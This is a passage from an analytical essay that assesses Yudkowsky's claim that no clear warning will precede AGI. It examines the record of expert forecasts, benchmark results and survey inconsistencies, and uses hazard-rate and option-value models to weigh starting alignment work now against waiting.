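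The more easily a project can be hidden, the weaker the evidence from seeing no sign of it. Suppose Constantin starts with a 10% chance that AGI is near, and thinks a project close to success would stay invisible half the time. Seeing no sign of one should lower her estimate to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or about 5%. If such a project would stay invisible 90% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 9%. The 90% assumption suits a wartime weapons programme, while the 50% assumption suits a field that publishes much of its work. Either way, Yudkowsky is right that her own sense of how difficult AGI is shouldn't count for much.

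### Promises that failed

Readers who discussed *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* online when it came out questioned how its examples were chosen. One complained that Yudkowsky had offered a couple of anecdotes without asking how typical they were. Another pointed out that people had been saying AI was ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive, and a third said much the same of fusion power.

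People retell Wilbur's remark because it was so wrong, and a correct forecast of fifty years would make a less interesting story. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by granting that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but he claims the remark sounds the same in both cases. To test that, we would need to know how often experts say "decades" when an invention is two years away, and how often they say it when the invention really is decades away. His examples show that experts sometimes say it when the invention is close. That is enough to answer someone who treats expert dismissal as proof, but it doesn't justify saying "very often".

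Experts have also erred in the other direction. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades. Seventy years later no fusion plant was selling electricity. The founders of AI were just as hopeful:

- In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later.
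- In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.
- In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected people to have largely solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

These men knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, so expertise doesn't stop people from expecting success too soon. Their mistaken predictions support Yudkowsky's claim that timing is hard to judge, but they are also evidence against treating his examples as a reason to expect AGI earlier than the experts do.

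### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a systematic study of 38 historical trends, such as the length of bridges and the power of explosives. The researchers extrapolated each trend and measured how many years early each new record came. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then grew by 200 units in five years, they would count a 95-year jump, because a century of progress had taken five years.

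Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten years of progress or more, and 15 had at least one equal to a century or more. Some of these jumps came from patchy data. When AI Impacts counted only jumps of a century or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend, it found them in 12 trends (32%), and just ten events caused all of them. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

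*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had shown a big jump, and the author guessed that about four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. These are one person's judgements after quick reading.

However, a sudden jump need not surprise anyone. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten clearest cases, including nuclear weapons and a 1987 superconductor that worked at temperatures physicists had thought impossible. But five of the ten were projects that people could see coming: a giant ship, a New York bridge, two transatlantic telegraph cables, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which crews openly competed to make for a newspaper's prize. Grace thinks an observer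 could even have predicted the jump in speed from intercontinental missiles by following the progress of rockets.

Smooth progress can also take people by surprise. AI Impacts found that airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate only once, in 1956. The Wrights' first aircraft was about as fast as an ocean liner. One reader of the Wikipedia-based study objected that a smooth curve means little if only a handful of specialists were watching it. AI Impacts also found no jump that large in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, though its image data covered only about two years.

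To support Yudkowsky's "very often", someone would have to compare a fair sample of dated expert forecasts with what happened, and nobody has. In the existing data, progress is usually gradual. Perhaps a tenth to a quarter of technologies show big, abrupt advances, and only some of those advances surprised the people following them. Failed promises are harder to count, but they were common in AI's first decades. This history justifies putting wide ranges on any estimate of when AGI will arrive, but it gives little reason to move the estimate closer.

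## Can experts say what AI will not do in the next few years?

Researchers who can't predict the date of a breakthrough decades in advance might still know what their field won't be able to do in two years. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay describes how he tested this at a conference, where most of a panel of eminent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

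After a silence, two people answered, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about AGI. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which a recent result had been between 50% and 60%.

Yudkowsky gave more weight to the panel's silence than to its answers. He reasoned that anyone whose model of progress could rule out AGI for decades should have ready examples of smaller feats that it ruled out for the next two years. The panelists seemed to have none ready, so he concluded that their confidence didn't come from a model.

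### What happened to the two predictions

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The result the panellist mentioned was little better than that. The test's designers thought a program would need common sense to do well.

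In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that this forecaster had one year left, so the deadline was around the end of 2018. He also pointed to a paper, submitted within 44 days of the conference, that had reached 70%. That paper probably used a different selection of questions, because *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original 285 sentences, 57.1%, to 2018. Systems reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on nearly the same sentences, and 89% in June on a related set. The prediction therefore held for its two years, but it would have failed if the deadline had been a year later.

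Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, concluded that passing it did not show common sense, let alone intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. As with chess, the task turned out to be easier than people had thought, so the test was a poor warning sign. In early 2020, Etzioni, who had polled AI researchers in 2016, published a list of signs that would indicate AGI was coming. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, the list included limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, on which a system had already scored 90%.

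The dishwasher prediction held for much longer. Ngo (2026) reported in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that on 27 January 2026 the robot maker Figure released a video of a humanoid unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes in cabinets and reloading the machine without human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the dishes were plastic, that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that nobody knew how well the robot would work in another kitchen.

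There is still no good public evidence that a robot can reliably unload a dishwasher in an ordinary home. Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) required an error rate below 1% and a time within 20% of a human's, and it ruled out videos that did not report malfunctions. Figure's video would not qualify. The humanoid in MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) cleaned the reporter's flat in October 2026, but people a few miles away were controlling it remotely.

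Roboticists can also be too pessimistic. Benjie Holson designed a set of household challenges for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to remain unsolved for a year or a year and a half. He told Scientific American that robots completed almost all of the challenges in three months.

Both of the panel's predictions came true, which weakens the panel as an example of experts failing to see two years ahead. But two predictions are very little evidence, since a forecaster who is right only half the time would still get both right a quarter of the time.

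The panel's silence is also hard to interpret. Naming the "least impressive" feat that AI won't achieve requires finding the exact limit of what it will be able to do, which is much harder than naming something well beyond that limit. A parent can be sure that her child won't be six feet tall next year and still hesitate to name the smallest height the child won't reach. The panel might have answered at once if Yudkowsky had asked whether AI would be running a hospital in two years. A wrong answer would also have been embarrassing, and Yudkowsky joked that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was there and would have had his company achieve any feat they named that was too easy.

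### Two dates for nearly the same event

Surveys give better evidence that experts lack stable models of progress. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked most of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. (Yudkowsky gives 44 and 121 years, probably because he counted from 2017.)

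A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Yudkowsky took the gap between them as a sign that the researchers could not make the estimate they were asked for and sensed which answer was socially desirable.

Readers of his essay offered a less damning explanation. Before the question about all occupations, the second group had to give automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just put a hard job many decades away will want to put "all jobs" even later, to be consistent.

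The survey's figures somewhat support this. Depending on where they had studied, respondents put the automation of AI research 80 to 124 years away, so their dates were already very late before they reached the final question. Those who had studied in Asia put it 109 years away, but put the automation of all jobs, which include AI research, 104 years away. This small contradiction could be noise, since the figures come from curves fitted to people's answers.

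If the order of the questions explains the gap, we need not suppose that anyone was trying to sound respectable. But the forecasts would still be unreliable, because a few warm-up questions would have moved them by several decades. The reader who proposed this explanation still thought the gap was strong evidence that respondents had not spent even five minutes thinking about the question beforehand.

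The gap persisted in 2022, when the two dates were 2060 and 2164. A year later Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and got 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. Both surveys kept the questions about particular occupations, so they can't show whether question order caused the gap. Grace, Stewart and colleagues did not know the cause, but suggested that some people may think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written early that year, still treats this as the most recent large survey, so nobody knows whether the gap has since closed.

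In the 2023 survey, forecasts for the same milestone also varied with how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a particular year. For machines that can do every task, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The difference between tasks and occupations can't explain this gap, because both forecasts are about tasks.

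Researchers also misjudged which tasks would be hard. In 2016 they predicted that AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and less than six years to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. Within a decade AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But in *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet faced.

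### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky has since made a forecast of the kind he asked the panel for. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, discussed whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano thought most AI academics would agree with him and most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky did.

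On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. The ability had arrived in time, though people could still argue over whether the result met every term of the original challenge.

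Yudkowsky made the better forecast, though he didn't predict the result either. A common way to score forecasters is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave it 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky scores log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, which doubles his weight relative to Christiano's in a combined forecast. If no AI had managed it, Christiano would have scored log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable for observers not to change their minds much.

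One commenter who had thought about it more, a former Olympiad silver medallist and juror at a similar contest, pointed out that existing algebra software could probably solve most of the geometry problems once someone had translated them into equations. Gold would then require solving only a few of the easier remaining problems, at least in a favourable year. OpenAI's model did not win that way, but the comment shows that someone who knew the contest could find reasons to expect success sooner than either forecaster did.

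Christiano also said beforehand that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Yudkowsky's argument requires that people can learn little from such signs about how much time is left, but Christiano, who was well informed, expected to learn a fair amount from one.

Barnett and Besiroglu did worse with their bet. They were responding to a post that gave dangerously capable AI a more than 30% chance of arriving within three to seven years and called on leaders of the effective altruism movement to pull the "fire alarm". They bet at even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026. The seven included the Olympiad gold, the dishwasher robot, a training run costing a billion dollars, and high scores on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

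Barnett later called the bet a bad one even for somebody with long timelines. The bet set the bar on one benchmark at 80%, when the existing trend already pointed to more than 90% within a few years. He thought anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how poor the predictions were. Progress had been more predictable than the bettors realised, and they had not looked at the trends.

### Low scores that did not last

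A low score on a test can be a poor guide to how AI will do a year later, as results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Solving them would have been a natural answer to Yudkowsky's question. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, still far above the scores from eight months earlier.

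A benchmark score measures what models can do now, not what they will be able to do later, so this result is not a failed expert forecast. But it does show that AI doing very badly at a task today is a bad reason to rule out success within two years. A perfect score also doesn't show that AGI has arrived, just as 90% on Winograd schemas didn't show that models had common sense.

Recent expert forecasts have made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In its survey *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33% on one quarter's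 problems, though later scores could be lower because the set changes over time.

The panel's forecast for the length of tasks that AI can complete had a similar problem. The evaluation group METR measures task length by how long human experts take. In April 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

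### Where forecasters did well

Grace and colleagues' report on the 2016 survey gave reasons for optimism about forecasting AI. They wrote that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been strikingly regular over longer periods. They found similar regularity in some measures of AI performance. The average of many people's forecasts also tends to be more accurate than one person's forecast.

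A later survey tested this. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals and others who followed the field closely, forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, then a new OpenAI model.

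| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
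| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

In every row, the forecast was closer to the result than the starting point was, and two of the six forecasts were almost exact. These results contradict the claim that nobody can forecast AI even a year ahead. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

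However, skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the scores matter. Nobody can compile a table like this one for AGI itself until it arrives.

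### Wide ranges, including the near end

Yudkowsky wrote that the two-year problem is hard and the ten-year problem "laughably hard". The record supports him on ten years, but he overstates the case for shorter periods. Crowds can forecast measured abilities a year ahead with useful accuracy when there is a trend to follow. They still sometimes miss by a wide margin, and in recent years they have more often expected too little than too much, though towels and dishwashers are exceptions.

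Experts' state of knowledge has also changed since 2017, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, their estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task moved by only one year. It then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Experts do respond to evidence, but such a large change in one year suggests that they had little basis for the earlier date.

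The record rules out a narrow range of dates for AGI. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. These forecasts predate most of 2026's results, and agreement might come some time after AGI itself.

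Such a range does not justify being sure that AGI will arrive within five years, or that it won't arrive within twenty. It also has to include dates in the near future. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky in 2009 that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away, because his uncertainty was "in the exponent". In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admits that he should have taken more seriously the possibility that AI would change civilisation within a decade.

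He could have seen this from his own description of his uncertainty. If he had considered each tenfold range equally likely (one to ten years, ten to a hundred, a hundred to a thousand, and a thousand to ten thousand), he would have given superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years. Someone who has no idea when AGI will come can't assume it won't come in the next decade.

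## Is it rational to start now if no clear signal will come?

Someone who can neither expect AGI within a decade nor rule it out still has to decide when to start preparing. Yudkowsky's essay presents this as a choice between acting despite the uncertainty and saying "later" until it is too late. Simple probability supports part of his argument, but it also reveals options he leaves out.

### The twenty-sided die

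A commenter on the essay described rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, which takes 20 rolls on average. A player who has already rolled ten times without success still needs 20 more on average, because past rolls don't affect future ones. Even just before the roll that produces the 1, she expects to need another 20. She can predict that her estimate will be far off at that moment, but she can't make a better one.

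A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. For the die, the equivalent is 1 in 20 on every roll. If AGI has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, a sensible forecaster will say every year that it is 20 years away on average, even in the last year before it arrives. An expert who says "twenty years" just before a breakthrough may therefore have made no mistake. Yudkowsky expected people to know about as little shortly before AGI as they did in 2017, which roughly amounts to claiming that the hazard rate is constant.

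The wait is also often shorter than the average. About 40% of players roll a 1 within ten rolls, and about half within 14.

### Eight years of preparation

Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, so the chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−0.05t). Suppose also that preparing for it takes eight years and helps only if people finish before it arrives. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

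A group that starts now finishes in year eight. The chance that AGI has not arrived by then is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so even this group would finish too late about a third of the time. A group that plans to start in ten years finishes in year 18, and its chance of finishing before AGI arrives is e^(−0.9), or about 41%.

A group that waits for a signal needs a lead time (the time between the signal and AGI) of at least eight years. If the lead time is shorter, waiting fails however clear the signal is. If it is long enough, waiting succeeds with probability 67% × q, where q is the chance that the group recognises the signal. The 67% applies here too because no signal can help if AGI is already less than eight years away. If the group were certain to recognise a signal with enough lead time, waiting would do as well as starting now, because the absence of a signal would mean there was still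 time.

Early work may also be useless. Suppose work begun now has probability r of being relevant to the AGI that somebody eventually builds, and work begun after the signal is sure to be relevant. Starting now then succeeds with probability 67% × r. When the lead time suffices, and leaving costs aside, starting now beats waiting only if r exceeds q. If r is 30% and q is 50%, starting now succeeds 20% of the time and waiting 34%.

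Nobody knows beforehand whether the lead time will suffice. If there is a 50% chance that it will, and a 50% chance of recognising the signal, then waiting is worth 67% × 25%, and work with a 30% chance of being relevant is slightly better. Yudkowsky thinks the chance of a recognised signal with enough lead time is close to zero, in which case waiting nearly always fails and almost any r is enough to beat it. Even work with a 1% chance of being relevant would then be better than waiting, but it might still be a poor use of eight years.

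### How much depends on the hazard rate

The example assumes a known, constant hazard rate and a task that takes eight years however much money people spend on it. Preparation either succeeds completely or does nothing, nobody else is preparing, and there are no false alarms. The early work doesn't bring AGI closer or push it back, and its chance of being relevant doesn't depend on when AGI comes. All of these assumptions are questionable. The hazard rate is the easiest to vary:

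| Yearly hazard rate | Start now | Start in ten years | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| 2% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| 5% | 67% | 41% | 26 points |
| 10% | 45% | 17% | 28 points |

None of these rows includes a signal, yet the loss from a ten-year delay varies almost sixfold. If no alarm will come, waiting for one is pointless, but how urgent it is to start depends on the hazard rate, which Yudkowsky's essay doesn't give. Someone who thinks AGI is 200 years away on average can accept everything he wrote about alarms and still lose little by starting in 2036.

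The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made in spring 2026 fall between these extremes, at close to 2% a year.

A harder problem doesn't always strengthen the case for starting early. Another reader of the essay doubted that anyone would solve alignment within 50 years and thought serious work should therefore begin at once. At a 5% hazard rate, a 50-year task has an 8% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 5% chance if it starts in ten years. Starting now improves the odds by the same proportion as before, but it adds only three percentage points because the work will probably finish too late either way.

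### What people gain by waiting

The option value of waiting is economists' term for the benefit of delaying a choice until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied it in decisions about land, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later set out the model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a tract of land now or later. Development is permanent, and in the meantime she will learn how much the land is worth developed and undeveloped.

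If she waits until she knows which use is better, she can pick that one, so her expected value is E[max(develop, preserve)]. If she commits in advance, she has to pick the use that looks better on average, which gives her only max(E[develop], E[preserve]). The first value is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value.

Fisher showed that this is formally equivalent to the theory of business investment in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book. Imagine a factory that costs £1,000 and produces one item a year forever. The item sells for £100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either £150 or £50, with equal chances. At a 10% discount rate, the factory's expected income is worth £1,100, so building it now yields an expected profit of £100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up, in which case it makes £650.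 The expected profit from waiting is half of that, discounted by a year, or about £295, so the firm should wait even though building now is profitable.

Early alignment research resembles the factory in that researchers may design it for a kind of AI that nobody builds. A funder who waits can see which kind is coming and pay for research that fits.

Fisher adds that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting. If Yudkowsky is right that observers will know little more about when AGI will arrive until the end, waiting for a better estimate has almost no value. Observers may still learn a great deal about how the machines work, so the option value of waiting has to come mainly from that.

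In the worked example, starting in ten years instead of now cuts the chance of finishing from 67% to 41%. Waiting to learn more is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the work is relevant by a factor of about 1.65, for example from 30% to 50%. More generally, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of relevance exceeds the hazard rate. With a hazard rate of 2% a year, the same ten-year delay would need to raise the chance of relevance only from 30% to 37%.

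### Hanson's case for delay

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used to share a blog with Yudkowsky and debated AI risk with him there. He gave his reasons for waiting in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks people should normally deal with a problem once it has appeared in substantial form, because by then they will know more and the resources they saved will have grown. In his view, anyone who wants to start earlier has to explain why this problem is an exception.

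He asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to found a field to study nuclear war or invasions of privacy by the police. They would have had no idea what to study. He accepts that engineers anticipate failures that have never happened, for example by going through a nuclear plant's plans and asking what would happen if a particular pipe burst. But those engineers have plans to work from, and he thinks people can do very little of this with an abstract description of a future system.

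Stuart Russell's alien spaceship example uses a known arrival date thirty years away, while Hanson's medieval example uses a gap of a thousand years. They make opposite conclusions look obvious because each assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far away AGI is.

Hanson concedes that if AGI could arrive in a single jump at an unpredictable time, people would have to work ahead of time. Even an average wait of two centuries would mean a half-percent chance every year, which he calls "pretty high". But he thinks a single jump is unlikely, because progress in most fields comes from many small improvements. The more gradual the progress, the less the arrival date can vary. If AGI needs two centuries of steady work and people are halfway there, it won't arrive in the next five years, and a constant hazard rate greatly exaggerates the near-term risk.

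His evidence is that innovation is rarely "lumpy", or concentrated in a few large advances. In every academic field, he says, the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives also improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Citations measure how much attention researchers pay to an idea, which is a poor guide to how much it improves a machine. But AI Impacts' own study of historical trends also found that progress is usually gradual.

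In 2022 he repeated the challenge in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* He wrote that many experts on AI risk reject Yudkowsky's scenario of a single system that suddenly overtakes everyone, yet still consider work on AI risk urgent. If they expect gradual progress, he doesn't see why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable.

### Irreversible harm

The land example can also support starting early. Arrow and Fisher studied development that could permanently destroy something valuable, and they concluded that uncertainty was generally a reason to restrict it. People can stop funding research that turns out to be unnecessary, but if AGI causes a permanent catastrophe, nobody can use what they learned by waiting.

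In *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, Pindyck analysed both kinds of irreversibility together. A government cannot recover the money it sinks into an environmental policy, which favours waiting. But the policy may prevent permanent damage, and this "sunk benefit" favours acting now. The OECD likewise notes that a policy's costs and benefits may both be irreversible.

According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. Whether it is rational to start now therefore depends on how large the sunk costs and the possible damage are. Even a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify a small research programme, which sinks little money, but the same chance might not justify banning a whole industry, which has far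 larger unrecoverable costs.

The reply also works only if the early research reduces the danger. If the research is very unlikely to be relevant, doing it won't make the catastrophe any less permanent.

### Nobody will see the right moment

Hanson says that people should build up a field just before they need it. To do that, they must estimate how long preparation will take and how long remains until AGI, and start work when the two are equal. They may not know either number until it is too late to use it, partly because people find out how long a research problem takes by solving it.

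The rule fails if the hazard rate is constant. Suppose a funder decides to start as soon as her expected wait for AGI falls to eight years. Her estimate will stay at 20 years until the day AGI arrives, so she will never start. Even starting on an arbitrary date ten years from now would be better, because it would give her a 41% chance of finishing in time.

Hanson can answer that the hazard rate isn't constant, so her estimate will fall as AI improves. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is true. Crowds have forecast AI benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well, which suggests that people can follow AI's progress. But surveyed experts once moved their estimate 13 years earlier in a single year, a shift longer than the eight-year preparation.

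Hanson's own confidence that AGI was distant now looks misplaced. In 2019 he thought it was probably at least a century away, and he said the best judges were people who had worked in AI for a long time. In an online discussion that year, he called Paul Christiano's forecast "crazy extreme". Christiano had given a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty, which implies a hazard rate of about 2% a year. By 2026 the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied about the same rate for AGI, although the panel's definition excluded physical work and was therefore easier to meet. Hanson may still be right that people should wait for evidence that AGI is near, but the judges he recommended now expect it much sooner than he did.

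### Can money make up for lost time?

That discussion followed *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, in which Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, listed reasons for urgency that do not depend on a sudden takeover by one system. One was that aligned values might make an AI expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems lacked them, aligned systems might never catch up.

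Hanson replied that solving a problem mostly takes resources, not time. If a warning comes early enough and people can move resources quickly, waiting makes sense even if AI then changes fast. The worked example instead assumes that preparation takes eight years however much people spend. If ten times the money could shorten that to two years, a signal three years ahead would be enough.

Several commenters doubted that research can speed up this much. One compared alignment to general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times faster. Another pointed out that some problems need a single breakthrough a small team could make, as with public-key encryption. If each team has an independent chance of making the breakthrough, more teams make it more likely.

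Dai added that a donor can invest and give more later, but a researcher who stays out of alignment today does not cause more researchers to exist in ten years. If a shortage of talent limits the field both now and later, saved money may buy little. Dai also thought the safest approaches might depend on solving philosophical problems, which could take a century, so starting after a clear ten-year warning would be "pretty hopeless". Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected most of the useful work to begin once people could see the actual systems.

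Neither of them had measured how much extra money speeds up alignment research. That effect probably varies by task, as does the chance that early work will keep its value.

### Between now and never

The lack of an alarm rules out only the policy of doing nothing until one sounds. A group can still start on a fixed date, start small and expand as evidence builds up, or work on some problems now and leave others for later.

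A group can also combine these policies. In the earlier case, early work has a 30% chance of being relevant, and the group has a 50% chance of recognising a signal with enough lead time. Starting now succeeds 20% of the time and waiting succeeds 34% of the time. If the group starts now but also stays ready to begin again when a signal comes, and the two chances are independent, it succeeds with probability 67% × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 44%, though it may have to pay for two programmes.

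A foundation could also respond to smoke by degrees, doubling its spending each time its own estimate of the hazard rate doubles.

Yudkowsky might object that people who plan to start later keep postponing, as MIRI's would-be donors often did. That is a good reason to distrust vague intentions but not to reject a dated commitment, especially one that is hard to escape, such as money in a fund that must pay out by 2030. He granted that some students who put off donating were wise to do so. In his essay, he treats plans to start later mostly as excuses and never compares them with starting now.

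*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) compares two cases: AI arrives within 20 years, or in the 50 years after that. If it comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra year of work should count for more. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while later researchers can still prepare for a late one.

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as well suited to early arrival, and that ten times as much total work would be done before a late arrival. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival came out roughly three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival. But when he assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, preparing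 for late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable. He concluded that people should probably divide their efforts between the two. Only five to eight people answered each question, and he noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the result.

Models of how donors should spend their money also produce yearly spending rates rather than an all-or-nothing choice. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best plan is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to come within the decade, then spend about 3% of capital a year once the median date is within a few decades, and less if that date passes without AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports that the best rate in this model does not exceed 5% even with an aggressive timeline, but acknowledges that the model is wrong.

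Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached higher figures. They tentatively recommended that funders together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the field was spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule they found was only 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. Recommendations ranging from nothing to 35% a year are too far apart to settle a budget, but they show that "start now" can mean very different amounts of work.

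Hanson himself supports having a few people work on the problem now and others start later. He told AI Impacts that the right number of people working on a problem is "not zero at any time", because somebody has to keep checking whether it is time to work on it. He thought a dozen might be enough, or perhaps a hundred if the work was also interesting for other reasons. He suggested that they set up a tracking system, for example by having experts list what AI still can't do and record which items it has mastered, so that they could tell everyone else when to start.

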